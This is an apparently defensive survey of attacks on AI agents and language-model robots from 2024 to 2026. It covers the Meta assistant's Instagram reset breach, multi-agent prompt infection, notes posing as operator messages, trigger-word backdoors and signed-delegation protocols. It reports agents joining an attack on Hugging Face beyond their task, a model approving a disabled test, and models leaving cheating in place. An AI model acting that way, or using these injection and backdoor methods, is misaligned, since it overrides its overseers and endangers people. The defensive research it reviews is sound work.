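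Willison (2025) rejects the view that a defense with a 99% success rate is good enough because no security is perfect. Parameterized queries stop SQL injection completely when developers use them correctly, and correcting a mistake restores full protection. There is no comparable fix for a model that fails once in several hundred attacks.

Some other protections in this field cannot meet Willison's standard either. An attacker could in principle guess a drone's 48-bit authentication code, though the odds are tiny. GPT-6 Astra's failure rate in OpenAI's test was far higher, at about one in 480. That rate may be acceptable for an assistant that drafts replies for a person to check, but it is far too high if the model is the only barrier between a supplier's note and a robot carrying a heavy shelf.

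### The Instagram takeovers

The best-known attack on an AI assistant in 2026 depended much less on the model than early reports suggested. In March, Meta gave all Facebook and Instagram users access to an AI support assistant that could reset passwords, according to 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access to High-Profile Instagram*. At the end of May, attackers used it to take over accounts, including the Obama White House's and a senior US Space Force official's. They asked for a password reset and gave their own email address.

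The Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) lists 20,225 people affected. It dates the breach to 17 April and its discovery to 31 May, so Meta may have missed it for more than six weeks. According to internal Meta documents cited in Isaac and Tan's *In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked* (2026), the attackers attempted to breach about 34,000 accounts, succeeded with 20,000 and changed the user names of more than 3,500. The number of breaches may be somewhat too high. In a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, Meta called its count for that state an upper bound because some account owners may have reset their own passwords.

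Inside Retail's *How the Sephora Instagram hack exposed Meta’s AI weakness* reports that experts who spoke to Reuters in the first days linked the case to prompt injection. Willison (2026) disagreed, writing that the case "hardly even qualifies". The attackers had openly asked the assistant to do something Meta had built it to do, without hiding instructions in a document.

In its letter to the attorney general, *Incident Notification* (2026), Meta said that the assistant had worked as intended, but that a bug in separate code had left out a check. The system sent the reset link to whatever email address the requester gave, without confirming that it matched the one on the account. Meta has an obvious interest in clearing its AI product, but its account explains why a plain request was enough. It also shows that the check belongs in the code, where comparing the two addresses would have prevented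 even a completely misled model from sending the link to a stranger. A more suspicious model might have refused some of the requests, but that would have been a poor substitute for the check.

So the flaw was a missing ownership check, but it was still a case of the confused deputy, as SecurityWeek's *Meta AI Hands Over High-Profile Instagram Accounts to Hackers* called it. The support system had authority over every account, and the requester only had to name one. This resembles Hardy's compiler more closely than EchoLeak does, and Hardy's remedy fits it well. When a reset link goes only to the address on file, the ability to open that mailbox acts as a capability for the account, so naming someone else's account achieves nothing. Unitree's cloud service had the same flaw with robot keys, and no language model was involved.

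Meta wrote that the attackers could log in only to accounts whose owners had not turned on two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password. The attackers also said their method failed against accounts with this protection, according to Krebs on Security (2026).

Meta disabled the tool on the day it discovered the attacks, cancelled the outstanding reset links and made the affected users authenticate again. It promised to fix the address check before relaunching the tool. Isaac and Tan report that, according to the internal documents, Meta paused only one experiment, a chat for forgotten Instagram passwords, and left its other AI support channels running.

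## Experiments on agents that take instructions from other agents, 2024 to 2026

Since 2024, researchers have tested how readily language-model agents carry out requests from other agents. When one agent treats a misleading note as true, others may act on the mistake without seeing the note, as the fleet manager did in the warehouse.

Suppose the fleet manager is also a language-model agent and wrongly grants a request that seems to come from a peer. This could have three causes, and an authenticated channel would fix only one of them:

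| Cause | Example | Would an authenticated channel fix it? |
|---|---|---|
| The receiver can't tell who is speaking | A supplier's program poses as the scheduling agent | Yes, if the software rejects messages that fail the check |
| The receiver knows the sender but gives peers too much weight | Robot 1 asks for a move that it has no right to order | No, the message really does come from robot 1 |
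| The peer is genuine but mistaken | The scheduling agent believes the supplier's note | No, the message really does come from the scheduling agent |

Many systems are open to impersonation. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that agents often identify colleagues from the conversation and from role descriptions, both of which an outsider can fake. According to *Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (2026), current systems treat whichever process answers in an agent's place as that agent. But most of the experiments used genuine peers, so they mainly measure the other two causes, and often can't separate the two.

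### One command by three routes

The best-known result comes from *The Dark Side of LLMs* (Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues, 2025), which tested whether a model would run a command that gave an outsider control of the computer. The command reached the model in the user's text, in a document that the agent consulted while answering an innocent question, or through another agent. On this peer route, one agent read the document and passed the command to a second agent that could run it.

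The paper exists in two versions with very different figures:

| Source of the command | Models that ran it, first version (17 models) | Models that ran it, later version (18 models) |
|---|---|---|
| User's text | 41.2% | 94.4% |
| Document | 52.9% | 83.3% |
| Another agent | 82.4% | 100% |

In the first version, 14 models obeyed the peer. The summary table shows that seven of these, including GPT-4o and Claude 4 Opus, refused the same command from both the user and the document. Lupinacci and colleagues concluded that models treat other agents as inherently trustworthy. However, Gemini 2.5 Flash ran the command for the user and the document but refused it from a peer. The first version's tables are inconsistent. For example, the summary table includes Llama 3 8B among the seven, but another table shows that it ran the command from the user's text.

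The later version added a model and, more significantly, changed the scoring. The researchers tried six variants of the malicious message and counted a model as vulnerable if any of them worked. The figure of 100% therefore means that every model obeyed a peer at least once, but not necessarily every time.

The new scoring also reduces the difference between routes. Only one more model obeyed a peer than obeyed a user, and only three models resisted one of the other routes but gave in to a peer, compared with nine in the first version. The routes still differ for the most successful variant, which worked on every model through a peer. Its overall success rate of 85.2% implies an average of about 78% for the other two routes, assuming equal numbers of attempts.

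Even this difference may not be due to trust in peers. The paper's first version describes other differences between the tests, although the paper argues that its agents were built alike and that only the sender's identity could therefore explain the results. The user-text test asked the model to check the text for anything malicious, and the peer test did not. The receiving agent's instructions also described its job as carrying out operations for other agents, so it may have obeyed because its developer told it to.

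A change of setting can alter a model's behaviour even when no peer is involved. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) took harmful requests that five models had refused in chat and repeated them after giving the models tools. Depending on the model, 11% to 54% of those requests led to an unsafe action.

A cleaner test would change only the sender. *Same Payload, Different Channel* (2026) used this kind of design to compare chat messages with tool descriptions, keeping the harmful action and its justification identical. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) varied the sender named in messages that claimed authority. Across 16 models, agents acted on these messages at similar rates whichever sender was named. This is evidence against the idea that agents are especially likely to obey peers, although naming a peer in a message is not the same as having the agent work with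 one.

The work of Lupinacci and colleagues is good evidence that an attacker could reach models from 2024 and 2025 through another agent, but much weaker evidence that those models obeyed because the request came from an agent. Either way, an authenticated channel would not have stopped the attack, because the peer that passed on the command was genuine.

### Instructions that spread

A misled agent may also mislead the next one. *Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) studied malicious instructions that tell each agent to copy them into its own messages. The experiments used GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo, both now several generations old, in chains of agents where only the first agent read outside documents.

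The attack worked best when all the agents could see the full message history. When each agent saw only part of the history from the agents before it, success was about 20% lower, because any agent that failed to pass on the instructions stopped them from spreading further. In that setup, instructions that did not copy themselves rarely got past the second agent.

GPT-4o was more dangerous than GPT-3.5 Turbo because attacks on it succeeded more often overall and it carried out malicious tasks more accurately once it had accepted them. When an attack on GPT-4o failed, the model had usually ignored the instructions, whereas GPT-3.5 Turbo more often made mistakes in following them.

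Lee and Tiwari also simulated a town in which agents met in random pairs, starting with one compromised agent. The instructions reached everyone in an average of 4.7 turns in a town of 10, and about 11 in a town of 50. If each agent meets one other per turn, the number of compromised agents can at most double each turn, so reaching everyone would take at least four turns in the smaller town and six in the larger. This speed depended on the agents' memory, because the instructions soon died out unless they also manipulated the model that decided which memories were important.

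The simplest defence was to label each message with the name of the agent that wrote it. Used alone, this reduced successful attacks by only 5%. The surrounding software added the label, so the receiving agent had reliable information about the sender, but it usually followed the instructions anyway.

Labels worked much better in combination with other defences. Together with a special symbol marking text from other agents, they stopped every attack in the test. Attacks adapted to this combination might still succeed, because the symbol alone had also stopped every attack at first, but 76% succeeded once the researchers adapted their instructions to it.

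### What the defences cost

Agents that are suspicious of their colleagues may refuse legitimate requests as well as malicious ones. Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025) measured both effects in *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, using a simulated chemistry laboratory run by seven agents. They tested five OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to versions of GPT-4o, so these results are also dated. Once the agents had started their normal work, the researchers sent one of them a message meant to cause an explosion. They counted a run as safe if no agent told the laboratory robot to mix the dangerous chemicals.

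Some defences were general safety instructions. Others, which the paper calls vaccines, were false memories of having handled an earlier malicious request safely.

| Defence given to every agent | Safe runs |
|---|---|
| None | 76.7% |
| False memory of refusing | 83.3% |
| Instruction to beware of suspicious messages | 87.2% |
| Instruction to act against their spread | 87.8% |
| False memory of refusing and warning colleagues | 90.0% |

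Each row covers 180 runs, so the top-scoring defence beat the two safety instructions by only four or five runs, too few to say which of the three is best. Results also varied widely between models. GPT-4o mini was safe in half its runs without a defence. The false memory of refusing did not improve that rate, but the version that included warning colleagues raised it to 86.1%.

To measure how the defences affected cooperation, Peigné and colleagues gave agents six odd but harmless instructions in 5,400 trials. The defences tended to make agents less willing to follow these instructions, and for some models the safest agents were also the least cooperative. In the warehouse, a supervisor might ask for an aisle to stay empty all afternoon because an inspector is coming, and a wary agent could refuse because the request is unusual. A rule about who may close an aisle would avoid this problem,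 because it doesn't depend on how strange the request sounds.

### Telling an agent whom to trust

In *The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025) ran 1,488 conversations in which one agent asked for help from another that held sensitive information. They set the level of trust directly, using a prompt that told the holder how far to trust the other agent. They counted over-sharing whenever the holder revealed more than the task needed, for example by giving a project manager a list of names and salaries when the manager needed only the team's total pay.

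| Model | Over-sharing at low trust | At default trust | At high trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 5% | 34% | 41% |
| DeepSeek | 12% | 42% | 50% |
| Qwen | 13% | 37% | 56% |
| Llama 3 8B | 5% | 22% | 71% |

The software connecting the agents mattered too. At low trust, DeepSeek over-shared in 12% of conversations under one framework and 38% under another.

Agents told to trust a colleague clearly revealed more, but partly because they were obeying the prompt. Sharing may also have been sensible in some scenarios, such as one in which a company's warehouse is on fire, the manager can't move the gold alone, and a trusted employee asks for the door code. Xu and colleagues also write that trust made tasks succeed more often, but the success rates they give for Llama are identical to its over-sharing rates, so this benefit needs separate evidence.

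In these tests, agents over-shared more often when a request was urgent or out of scope (41% of conversations) than when they were talking to an overt impostor (20%). An authenticated channel could expose the impostor, but it would not stop agents from over-sharing with a genuine colleague who asks for too much in an emergency.

One defence divided each secret among several agents, and another added a guardian agent to check answers before they went out. At high trust, each roughly halved Llama's over-sharing rate, to 38% and 36% respectively. But at low trust, dividing the secrets raised DeepSeek's rate from 12% to 21%, partly because the scoring counted the extra messages between agents as a slight exposure.

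### Newer models

Current models are much better at refusing a teammate's unsafe requests, at least when the danger is obvious. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026) placed 18 models in small teams with a scripted teammate that kept pressing for an unsafe shortcut. Five flagship models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic resisted in 93% to 98% of tests. Seven models with downloadable weights averaged 75%, ranging from 56% to 94%.

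This does not repeat the experiment of Lupinacci and colleagues, because arguing for a shortcut differs from passing on a hidden command. But it does suggest that the best models no longer generally obey their peers. When those models failed, they had usually decided for themselves that breaking a rule was harmless. For instance, Claude Opus 5.5 approved a teammate's decision to switch off a faulty software test, although its instructions forbade this. It refused whenever switching off a check could hurt someone.

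Peers still had considerable influence when the stakes were low. In negotiations over shared supplies, the flagship models found the best deal for the team in 84% of runs with an ordinary teammate, but in only 14% with one who applied pressure and threatened to leave. The models could identify the speaker and had usually queried the teammate's needs before they accepted a worse offer. The deals were still worth 95% of the best possible total.

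The same models were also less reliable with inherited work, passing 97% of the tasks they started themselves but 81% of those they took over from a weaker model that had cheated or written a false record. In many of the failures, the new model noticed the cheating and left it in place. Verifying which model had done the earlier work would not have corrected the cheating.

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?*, tested the effect of credentials more directly. Agents received claims they could not check, such as that someone had approved an expense, and decided whether to act on them. When given evidence that the sender was authentic and had authority, Claude Sonnet 5 acted on false claims more often, by 33 to 42 percentage points, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super did so by 33 to 38 points. Both models also acted on true claims more often, by similar amounts,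 so the credentials made them rely more on the sender without helping them tell true claims from false ones.

Identity without authority had a less consistent effect. When the message identified a verified sender, Nemotron's rate of acting on false claims fell from 50% to 0%, but it also acted on far fewer true ones. Claude's rate for false claims stayed at 0% and Llama 4 Maverick's at 98%. Nemotron also responded strongly to irrelevant details, so its change may have had little to do with identity.

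In another of these experiments, a guard outside the model rejected every request that lacked valid authorization. But Zhu and colleagues also found that the guard let a false claim through when a compromised but authorized party had signed it. *PCM* (2026) makes the same point about a lying agent that signs its own messages.

### Simulated teams and deployed ones

All these experiments used artificial teams, so the rates they report don't show how likely an incident is in a real one. Lupinacci and colleagues gave an agent free use of a computer's command line, which a careful operator would restrict. Xu and colleagues switched off tools, network access and memory, so a leak could occur only as text in a conversation. Zhu and colleagues state that their synthetic tasks do not show how often such failures happen in deployed systems.

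Simulations can also make agents look safer than they are. The tests by Wu and colleagues lasted three to eight rounds of conversation, whereas a deployed agent may work with the same colleagues for weeks and be distracted by other tasks. In a related test of whether agents would help a colleague without being asked, three models did so in 92% of runs on a quiet day and 72% on a busy one. Agents might also comply with unsafe requests more often on a busy day, but that test did not measure this.

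Results from one team of agents may not carry over to a team with a different structure. Zhu and colleagues varied the route a message took to the agent that would act on it. The route made no large difference when the wording stayed the same. But when agents along the way could rewrite the message, changing the route cut harmful actions by 33 points for GPT-5.4 in one comparison and raised them by 7 for Llama. An operator therefore has to test the team as deployed, including every agent that summarizes or forwards a request.

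At least one relevant incident has occurred outside these simulations. In July 2026, OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity benchmark found a way to communicate with each other and joined an attack on the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, even though they had recognized that this was outside their task. According to Wu and colleagues, the evaluation group METR attributed their participation partly to "a general inclination to help their 'peers'". The agents really were peers, so authentication would have confirmed their identities but given them no reason to refuse.

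## Robots commanded through language models, 2023 to 2026

A robot that runs on a language model may act on anything its microphone or camera picks up, not only on messages from operators and peers. Suppose robot 2 now has such a model, and the supervisor tells it aloud to fetch a crate from bay 4. The request reaches the wheels in four steps:

| Step | What happens | What authentication usually covers |
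|---|---|---|
| 1 | The microphone and camera pick up speech, objects and any visible text | Nothing |
| 2 | The model reads all this, along with a list of the robot's functions, and chooses a function call such as "go to bay 4" | Nothing |
| 3 | Ordinary software turns the call into a ROS message or a command in the maker's own format | Attaches proof of which program sent the message, if security is on |
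| 4 | The wheel driver receives the message and moves the robot | Checks that proof |

*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes a planner in which a language model receives a map of places and objects and plans by calling functions, such as one that drives to a named destination. Products use this design too. According to heise online's *39C3*, Unitree's G1 humanoid uses ChatGPT's model to turn spoken commands into actions, and researchers used this route to attack the robot's own software.

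A note on a crate in the camera's view, with instructions to use a different bay, could lead the model to choose "go to bay 1". Steps 3 and 4 would work exactly as before. The driver would confirm that the command came from the robot's planner and that nobody had altered it, and then carry it out, even though it came from a stranger's note. Such a note might be enough to change a command before SROS2 protects it, whereas in the experiment by Shen and colleagues someone had to install hostile code on the robot to do so.

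*When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) distinguishes two ways for an attacker's text to reach the model. The attacker may tamper with the task instruction on its way to the robot, or leave text in the robot's surroundings, such as a note on a crate. A signature on the supervisor's instruction, checked before the model reads it, would expose the tampering. It would not protect against the note, because the note is not part of the signed instruction.

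### Misleading speech and signs

At the Black Hat USA security conference in August 2026, a team called BT6 presented tests on a Unitree Go2 robot dog. Antipov (2026), in *Взлом? Не, просто поговорили — и робопес Unitree напал на человека*, reports that the team used two of Google's robotics models and only the robot's own camera and microphone. Speech near the robot or an image in front of its camera could make it behave more aggressively. The team did not need stolen credentials or altered firmware. According to the headline, the robot attacked a person, but the text describes only a marked change in behaviour. It mentions no injury, number of trials, or fix for the way the models treated speech and images.

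BT6 also described robots that ignore, delay or reinterpret an operator's later commands because of earlier input. A spoken "stop" that passes through the same model is therefore unreliable. The team found a command in the Go2's firmware that switches off obstacle avoidance. Designers should leave that command out of the functions the model can call.

Signs have redirected a moving robot too. In *CHAI* (2025), Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues used software to design misleading signs for models that steer cars and drones. According to UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots* (2026), printed versions overrode the navigation of a small robotic car in the halls of a university building. The page does not give the number of trials for the car. The highest success rates it reports are 95.5% for drones tracking an object, 81.8% for driverless cars and 68.1%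 for drone landings. The drones flew only in simulators.

The largest set of trials used photographs instead of a moving robot. Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, photographed a table with plastic fruit, vegetables and three coloured baskets, and asked models which item a robot arm should pick up and where it should put it. Each photograph included a paper note. In 5,400 trials with misleading notes, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the answer the note was written to produce 29.4% of the time, GPT-4o 27.0% and Qwen3-VL-32B 5.0%. In another 270 trials with a harmless note, no model made this kind of error.

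Notes that looked like ordinary labels never worked. The most effective notes were written as messages from the robot's system, its operator or a safety authority, and they succeeded in 57% to 80% of trials on GPT-4o and Gemini, depending on the operator's command. The models were responding to a claim of authority they could not check. More detailed commands did not protect the models. Gemini followed 21% of the notes when the operator only named a basket, but 41% when the operator spelled out the whole sorting rule, because some notes then replaced the rule.

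Samarakoon and colleagues conclude that the models knowingly deferred to the notes, because 99.9% of successful attacks came with an explanation that mentioned the note. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the answer format put the explanation after the choice. They also argue that Qwen did well mainly by overlooking the notes, and that it complied whenever it mentioned one. The second claim is inconsistent with their own percentages, which imply that Qwen mentioned and rejected a note in about 345 trials and complied in about 90.

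All three models are now old. *Devil in the Lens* (2026) tested twelve models for wearable devices, including the newer Gemini 3 Flash, and found that they still had trouble distinguishing text in the surroundings from the user's intent. OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra suggest that the latest models may resist better, but those tests did not include robots reading signs.

### The knife demonstration at IROS 2026

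A demonstration from the IROS robotics conference in October 2026 showed an attack on a different layer. *Nightmare Humanoid Robot Scenario* (Koetsier, 2026) presented it as a warning about humanoids, in which a hacked robot stabbed a "human" hand, but the underlying paper, *MuTRAP* (Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues, 2025), describes an industrial arm on a wheeled Segway base, along with a toy knife and a toy hand.

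Al Nahian and colleagues describe an attack made before a robot goes into use. The attacker plants it in a small set of parameters that adapts a general language model to one robot's job. The general model, which runs on a central server, stays unchanged. The altered planner behaves normally until a request contains a particular word, and then it produces a harmful plan. In tests of the written plans from seven models, the trigger words worked 97% to 100% of the time, and at least 99.4% of ordinary requests got a normal plan. They report no success rate for the physical robot arm.

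Nothing here checked where the parameters came from. A signature on the parameter file would reveal later tampering, but the paper assumes the attacker supplies the training data or has access to the training itself, so the owner might sign a file that was already compromised. Authenticating speakers would limit who could use the hidden words but would not remove those words. The paper leaves defences to future work.

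### Who may speak to a robot

In a warehouse, several people may be within earshot of robot 2, and they should not all have the same authority. Anyone should be able to stop it. A worker may ask it to give way, but only the supervisor may send it to a bay. Text typed into an app can at least come from a logged-in user, whereas speech reaches the model as words without a sender. Three measures could supply part of what is missing:

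| Measure | What it adds | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker recognition | Evidence of whose voice gave the command | Recordings and imitations of that voice, and all written text |
| A button to hold while speaking | Evidence that someone at the controls means to give a command now | Who is holding it, and what else the microphone and camera pick up |
| Confirmation on the supervisor's own device | Approval of one specific plan by a known person | Careless approval, and changes in the bay after approval |

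Speaker recognition helps only if software outside the model acts on the result. If the software only adds "unknown speaker" to the model's input, the model may still obey the command, as agents usually did when Lee and Tiwari labelled messages with their senders.

Confirmation is the most effective safeguard because it comes after the model has made its choice. The supervisor's device could then sign the plan itself, "robot 2, go to bay 4", as well as the spoken request. Ordinary software should produce the on-screen text from the function calls, since a misled model might also write a misleading summary. Confirmation takes the supervisor's time, and a person who approves hundreds of moves a day will stop reading them, so it makes more sense to reserve it for unusual or dangerous moves.

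A robot that reads an instruction on a sign has no speaker to recognise. UC Santa Cruz lists authentication of the written instructions that robots perceive as future work for the *CHAI* team. A warehouse could print a digitally signed code on its official signs and have its robots accept written instructions only from those signs. But a copy of a genuine sign would pass this check wherever it hung. To prevent this, the signed text would have to include the sign's location, much as a signed command has to include a time.

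### Checking a plan before the motors move

Another defence is to check the model's proposed actions in case it has been misled. An early version, *Plug in the Safety Chip* (2023), translated safety rules from ordinary language into temporal logic, a formal notation for what must always, never or eventually happen. Software then blocked any proposed action that would break a rule.

RoboGuard, the system that Ravichandran and colleagues built, adapts its rules to the robot's surroundings. It starts from three general ones: respect privacy, harm nobody and avoid hazardous areas. A second language model, which never sees the user's request, applies them to the current map. If the map shows a person in bay 4, it might write:

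G ¬ goto(bay 4)

G means "at every step" and ¬ means "not", so the robot may never go to bay 4 while this rule is in force. Ordinary software then checks the plan one action at a time. A plan to drive to aisle 2 and then to bay 4 fails at the second action, however persuasive the request was.

In simulation, RoboGuard cut the share of harmful requests that led to unsafe plans from 92.3% to 2.3%. The requests had been rewritten to get past the planner's refusals. When the attacker could see the guard's internal state, the share rose to 5.2%. On a wheeled robot, all 35 rewritten harmful requests succeeded without the guard and none with it. RoboGuard caused no false refusals in either setting, though each test had only ten safe tasks.

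Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the final plan always obeys the formal rules, but there is no proof that the second model wrote the right rules. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) notes that a formally valid plan can still miss what the user meant by "safe" if the assumptions about the surroundings are wrong. RoboGuard also depends on an accurate map, and it can't protect a person the robot has not yet detected.

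Taheri, Taban and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots*, found such errors in practice. In one case, RoboGuard's second model forbade the robot to turn an oven off, although the danger was leaving it on. They compared RoboGuard with their own system, RuleGraph, and with SafePlan, which screens the request and then checks the plan against conditions. RuleGraph splits a request into parts, drops the harmful ones and checks a plan for the rest against each relevant rule.

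| Defence | Attacks that succeeded, 70 harmful requests | Attacks that succeeded, 97 mostly mixed requests | Mixed set handled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.6% | 100% | 0% |
| RoboGuard | 5.7% | 9.3% | 16.5% |
| SafePlan | 2.9% | 5.2% | 19.6% |
| RuleGraph | 0% | 0% | 83.5% |

The last column exaggerates RuleGraph's lead. Taheri and colleagues wrote the mixed requests to test whether a defence could carry out the harmless part of a request and refuse the rest, which the other two systems do not attempt. The column also counts incomplete plans as failures, so it doesn't measure false refusals. In a separate test, RuleGraph completed all 40 safe requests, but with so few trials the true rate of false refusals could still be as high as 7%.

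RuleGraph is also less rigorous than RoboGuard, because it states its rules in ordinary language and uses a language model to judge whether a plan obeys them. It may need up to seven rounds of planning and judging at each stage, while RoboGuard calls its second model once per check.

Both systems need a plan that software can read. Some newer models turn images and instructions directly into movements, without first producing a list of function calls. A guard for such a robot has to correct its movements, for instance when a collision is imminent. It may be hard to tell from those movements which bay the robot is heading for.

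### Safe actions that nobody authorised

Most of the misleading notes in the sorting experiment called for something harmless, such as putting a banana in the wrong basket, which none of RoboGuard's three rules forbids. Likewise, if bay 4 is empty and a supplier's note sends robot 2 there, the robot breaks no safety rule. Checking what is in the bay can't establish whether the move was authorized, because that depends on who requested it, and the plan "go to bay 4" is the same whether the supervisor or the supplier caused it.

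Someone with no authority over a robot can still make it stop. Steinberg and Gal (2026) found in *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots* that short phrases resembling safety warnings, added to a robot's audio, could make its model halt or disrupt the task. They tested four models and seven defences that relied on extra instructions to the model, and found that such defences involve a trade-off, since a robot that ignores strangers' warnings might also ignore a true one.

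Samarakoon and colleagues tested three defences that address the source of an instruction instead of its danger. The table gives the share of misleading notes that still worked:

| Defence | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 29.4% | 5.0% |
| Instruction to ignore text in the scene | 6.7% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Second check of the plan against the operator's command | 4.1% | 2.9% | 0% |
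| Covering all text in the picture | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Covering the text removed the problem, but a warehouse robot often has to read labels to find the right crate. The second check leaves labels readable and comes closest to testing whether the operator authorised the move. The comparison was easy because each command either named the right basket or gave the rule for choosing it. If the operator had only asked the robot to "make some room by the door", a plan that followed the note might have fitted the command just as well.

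## Signed delegation between software agents, 2025 and 2026

Robot 2 could distinguish a move the supervisor wanted from one caused by a supplier's note if each order came with signed proof of who authorized it and every program along the way passed that proof on. Several designs for such proof appeared in 2025 and 2026. They are meant to fill a gap left by two protocols that many agents already use, one for reaching tools and one for reaching other agents.

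### What the two protocols authenticate

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, connects an agent to tools, such as a file store or a function that requests a move. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) announced the fifth and current revision and reported more than 400 million monthly downloads of the protocol's developer kits.

The first version of the Model Context Protocol had no common method of authorization. The protocol adopted OAuth in March 2025, according to its change log (Model Context Protocol, 2025). OAuth is a standard that lets a program use part of a person's access to a service without learning the person's password. An authorization server prompts the person for approval and gives the agent an access token, which the agent sends with every request. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the tool's server then checks that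 the token is valid, was meant for that server and covers the requested action. These are bearer tokens, so anyone who obtains one can use it.

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) requires a tool's server to refuse tokens issued for other servers and forbids it from passing tokens on. Without these rules, a service could take a token that an agent gave it for one purpose and use it elsewhere in the agent's name. The July revision also tightens how an agent checks which authorization server sent a response. One agent may deal with a dozen such servers, and an attacker could exploit any confusion between them, as Tigera's *MCP’s Auth Hardening* describes.

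The MCP specification makes authorization optional, so a developer can leave it out and still comply. *AIP* (Prakash, 2026) cites a 2025 scan by the security company Knostic in which none of about 2,000 MCP servers required authentication. The share that require it has probably risen since then, because the protocol adopted OAuth that same year.

An agent's permissions can also grow as it works, which is the opposite of attenuation. If a server refuses a request because the token lacks a permission, the agent may ask the authorization server for a new token that combines the old permissions with the missing one. An agent that needed to change one file may still be able to change files hours later.

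The second protocol, Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google released in 2025, lets agents give each other work. Each agent publishes an "agent card" describing what it does and how to reach it. Since version 0.3, from July 2025, the publisher can sign the card, which proves that the holder of a particular key published it and that nobody has altered it. Signing is optional, and Prakash notes that the identities in the cards are self-declared. Even a signed card would only help the fleet manager recognise the scheduling agent, not show that the supervisor had released a delivery.

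Few deployed agents sign their requests. The 2025 AI Agent Index surveyed 30 agent systems and found only one that did, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent (cited in Dalugoda, 2026, *HDP*).

### What robot 2 can verify

Suppose the supervisor releases delivery 318 and authorizes the scheduling agent to arrange its moves. The agent asks the fleet manager for a move, and the fleet manager orders robot 2 to make it. If every connection used MCP, the protocol would forbid the fleet manager from forwarding the scheduling agent's token. The fleet manager would get its own token for robot 2, so robot 2 could identify only the fleet manager. The rule prevents one kind of confused deputy problem, but it also removes the only link between the order and the supervisor.

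How much of that link robot 2 can recover depends on what comes with the order:

| Proof that comes with the order | What robot 2 can verify | What it still can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Bearer token | Whoever sent this has a valid token for moving robot 2 | Who is using the token, and on whose behalf |
| Token naming a user and an agent | The authorization server states that the fleet manager is acting for the supervisor | Whether the supervisor released this delivery |
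| Chain of signed, narrowed grants | The supervisor released delivery 318, and each program passed on no more than it had received | Whether the scheduling agent chose the move for a good reason |

An existing OAuth extension called token exchange can produce the second kind. The fleet manager exchanges the token it received for a new one that names the supervisor as the user and the fleet manager as the acting party. Prakash writes that the new token has no record of the original chain, but as Dalugoda points out, the standard allows one acting party's entry to contain the previous one, so the token could list the scheduling agent too. Under the standard, however, receivers may use the earlier entries only as information, not to make access decisions. The agents also don't sign their own entries, so robot 2 has to trust the authorization server's record of the chain.

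In the third kind, each party signs its own step. For delivery 318, the chain might contain:

| Signed by | Grant |
|---|---|
| Supervisor | The scheduling agent may arrange moves of delivery 318 to bays 3, 4 or 5 until noon, and may pass this on |
| Scheduling agent | The fleet manager may have delivery 318 moved to bay 4 until 10:00 |
| Fleet manager | Robot 2 is to take delivery 318 to bay 4 before 09:30 |

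Robot 2 verifies the three signatures and checks that no line allows more than the line above it. If the fleet manager had written "bay 6", the check would fail. If a supplier's note leads the scheduling agent to request a move for delivery 402, which the supervisor never released, the agent has no grant for that delivery and can't forge the supervisor's signature. Robot 2 therefore refuses the order, even though it comes from the genuine fleet manager. Robot 2 checks signatures with public keys, so unlike a machine that checks macaroons, it can't make grants of its own.

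### How the main proposals differ

In January 2025 Tobin South and colleagues published *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, which extends OAuth and OpenID Connect, its companion standard for logging in. It uses three linked tokens: one identifies the user, one identifies the agent, and one records what the user has delegated to that agent. This design suits companies that already run OAuth, and it shows whom an agent represents. Longer chains of delegation are harder to handle, and South's later white paper, *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, lists agents that delegate repeatedly as a separate use case.

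Prakash's Agent Identity Protocol (AIP), from March 2026, implements the chain. The first block of the token sets the permissions, a spending limit, an expiry time and how many times agents may pass the grant on. Each agent then adds a block, signed with its own key, that names the next agent and states the purpose of the delegation. A block that widens a permission makes the token invalid. The last agent can also add a record of the result and its cost. Long-lived agents get identities tied to their organisation's internet domain, while a helper agent that exists for one task can use its public key as its name, so it needs no registration. The cryptography comes from Biscuit, an existing token format that had no way to identify agents and no standard way to be sent over MCP and A2A.

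Human Delegation Provenance (HDP), which Dalugoda of the company Helixar published in the same month, looks similar but records permissions without enforcing them. An HDP token starts with a signed statement of what a person authorized, partly in ordinary language, and each agent adds a signed line that summarizes its action. Anyone with the issuer's public key and the current session number can verify the token without a network connection, which would suit a robot with poor reception. The seven checks cover matters such as signatures, expiry and the length of the chain, but do not compare the action with what the person allowed. If the fleet manager ordered a move to bay 6 that the person had not allowed, the token could still pass every check, and other software would have to detect the mismatch.

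HDP's first version also signs every line with the issuer's key, so the signatures can't prove which agent added a line. A shared fleet key has the same limitation, since it can't prove which drone sent a message. Dalugoda plans separate keys for the next version.

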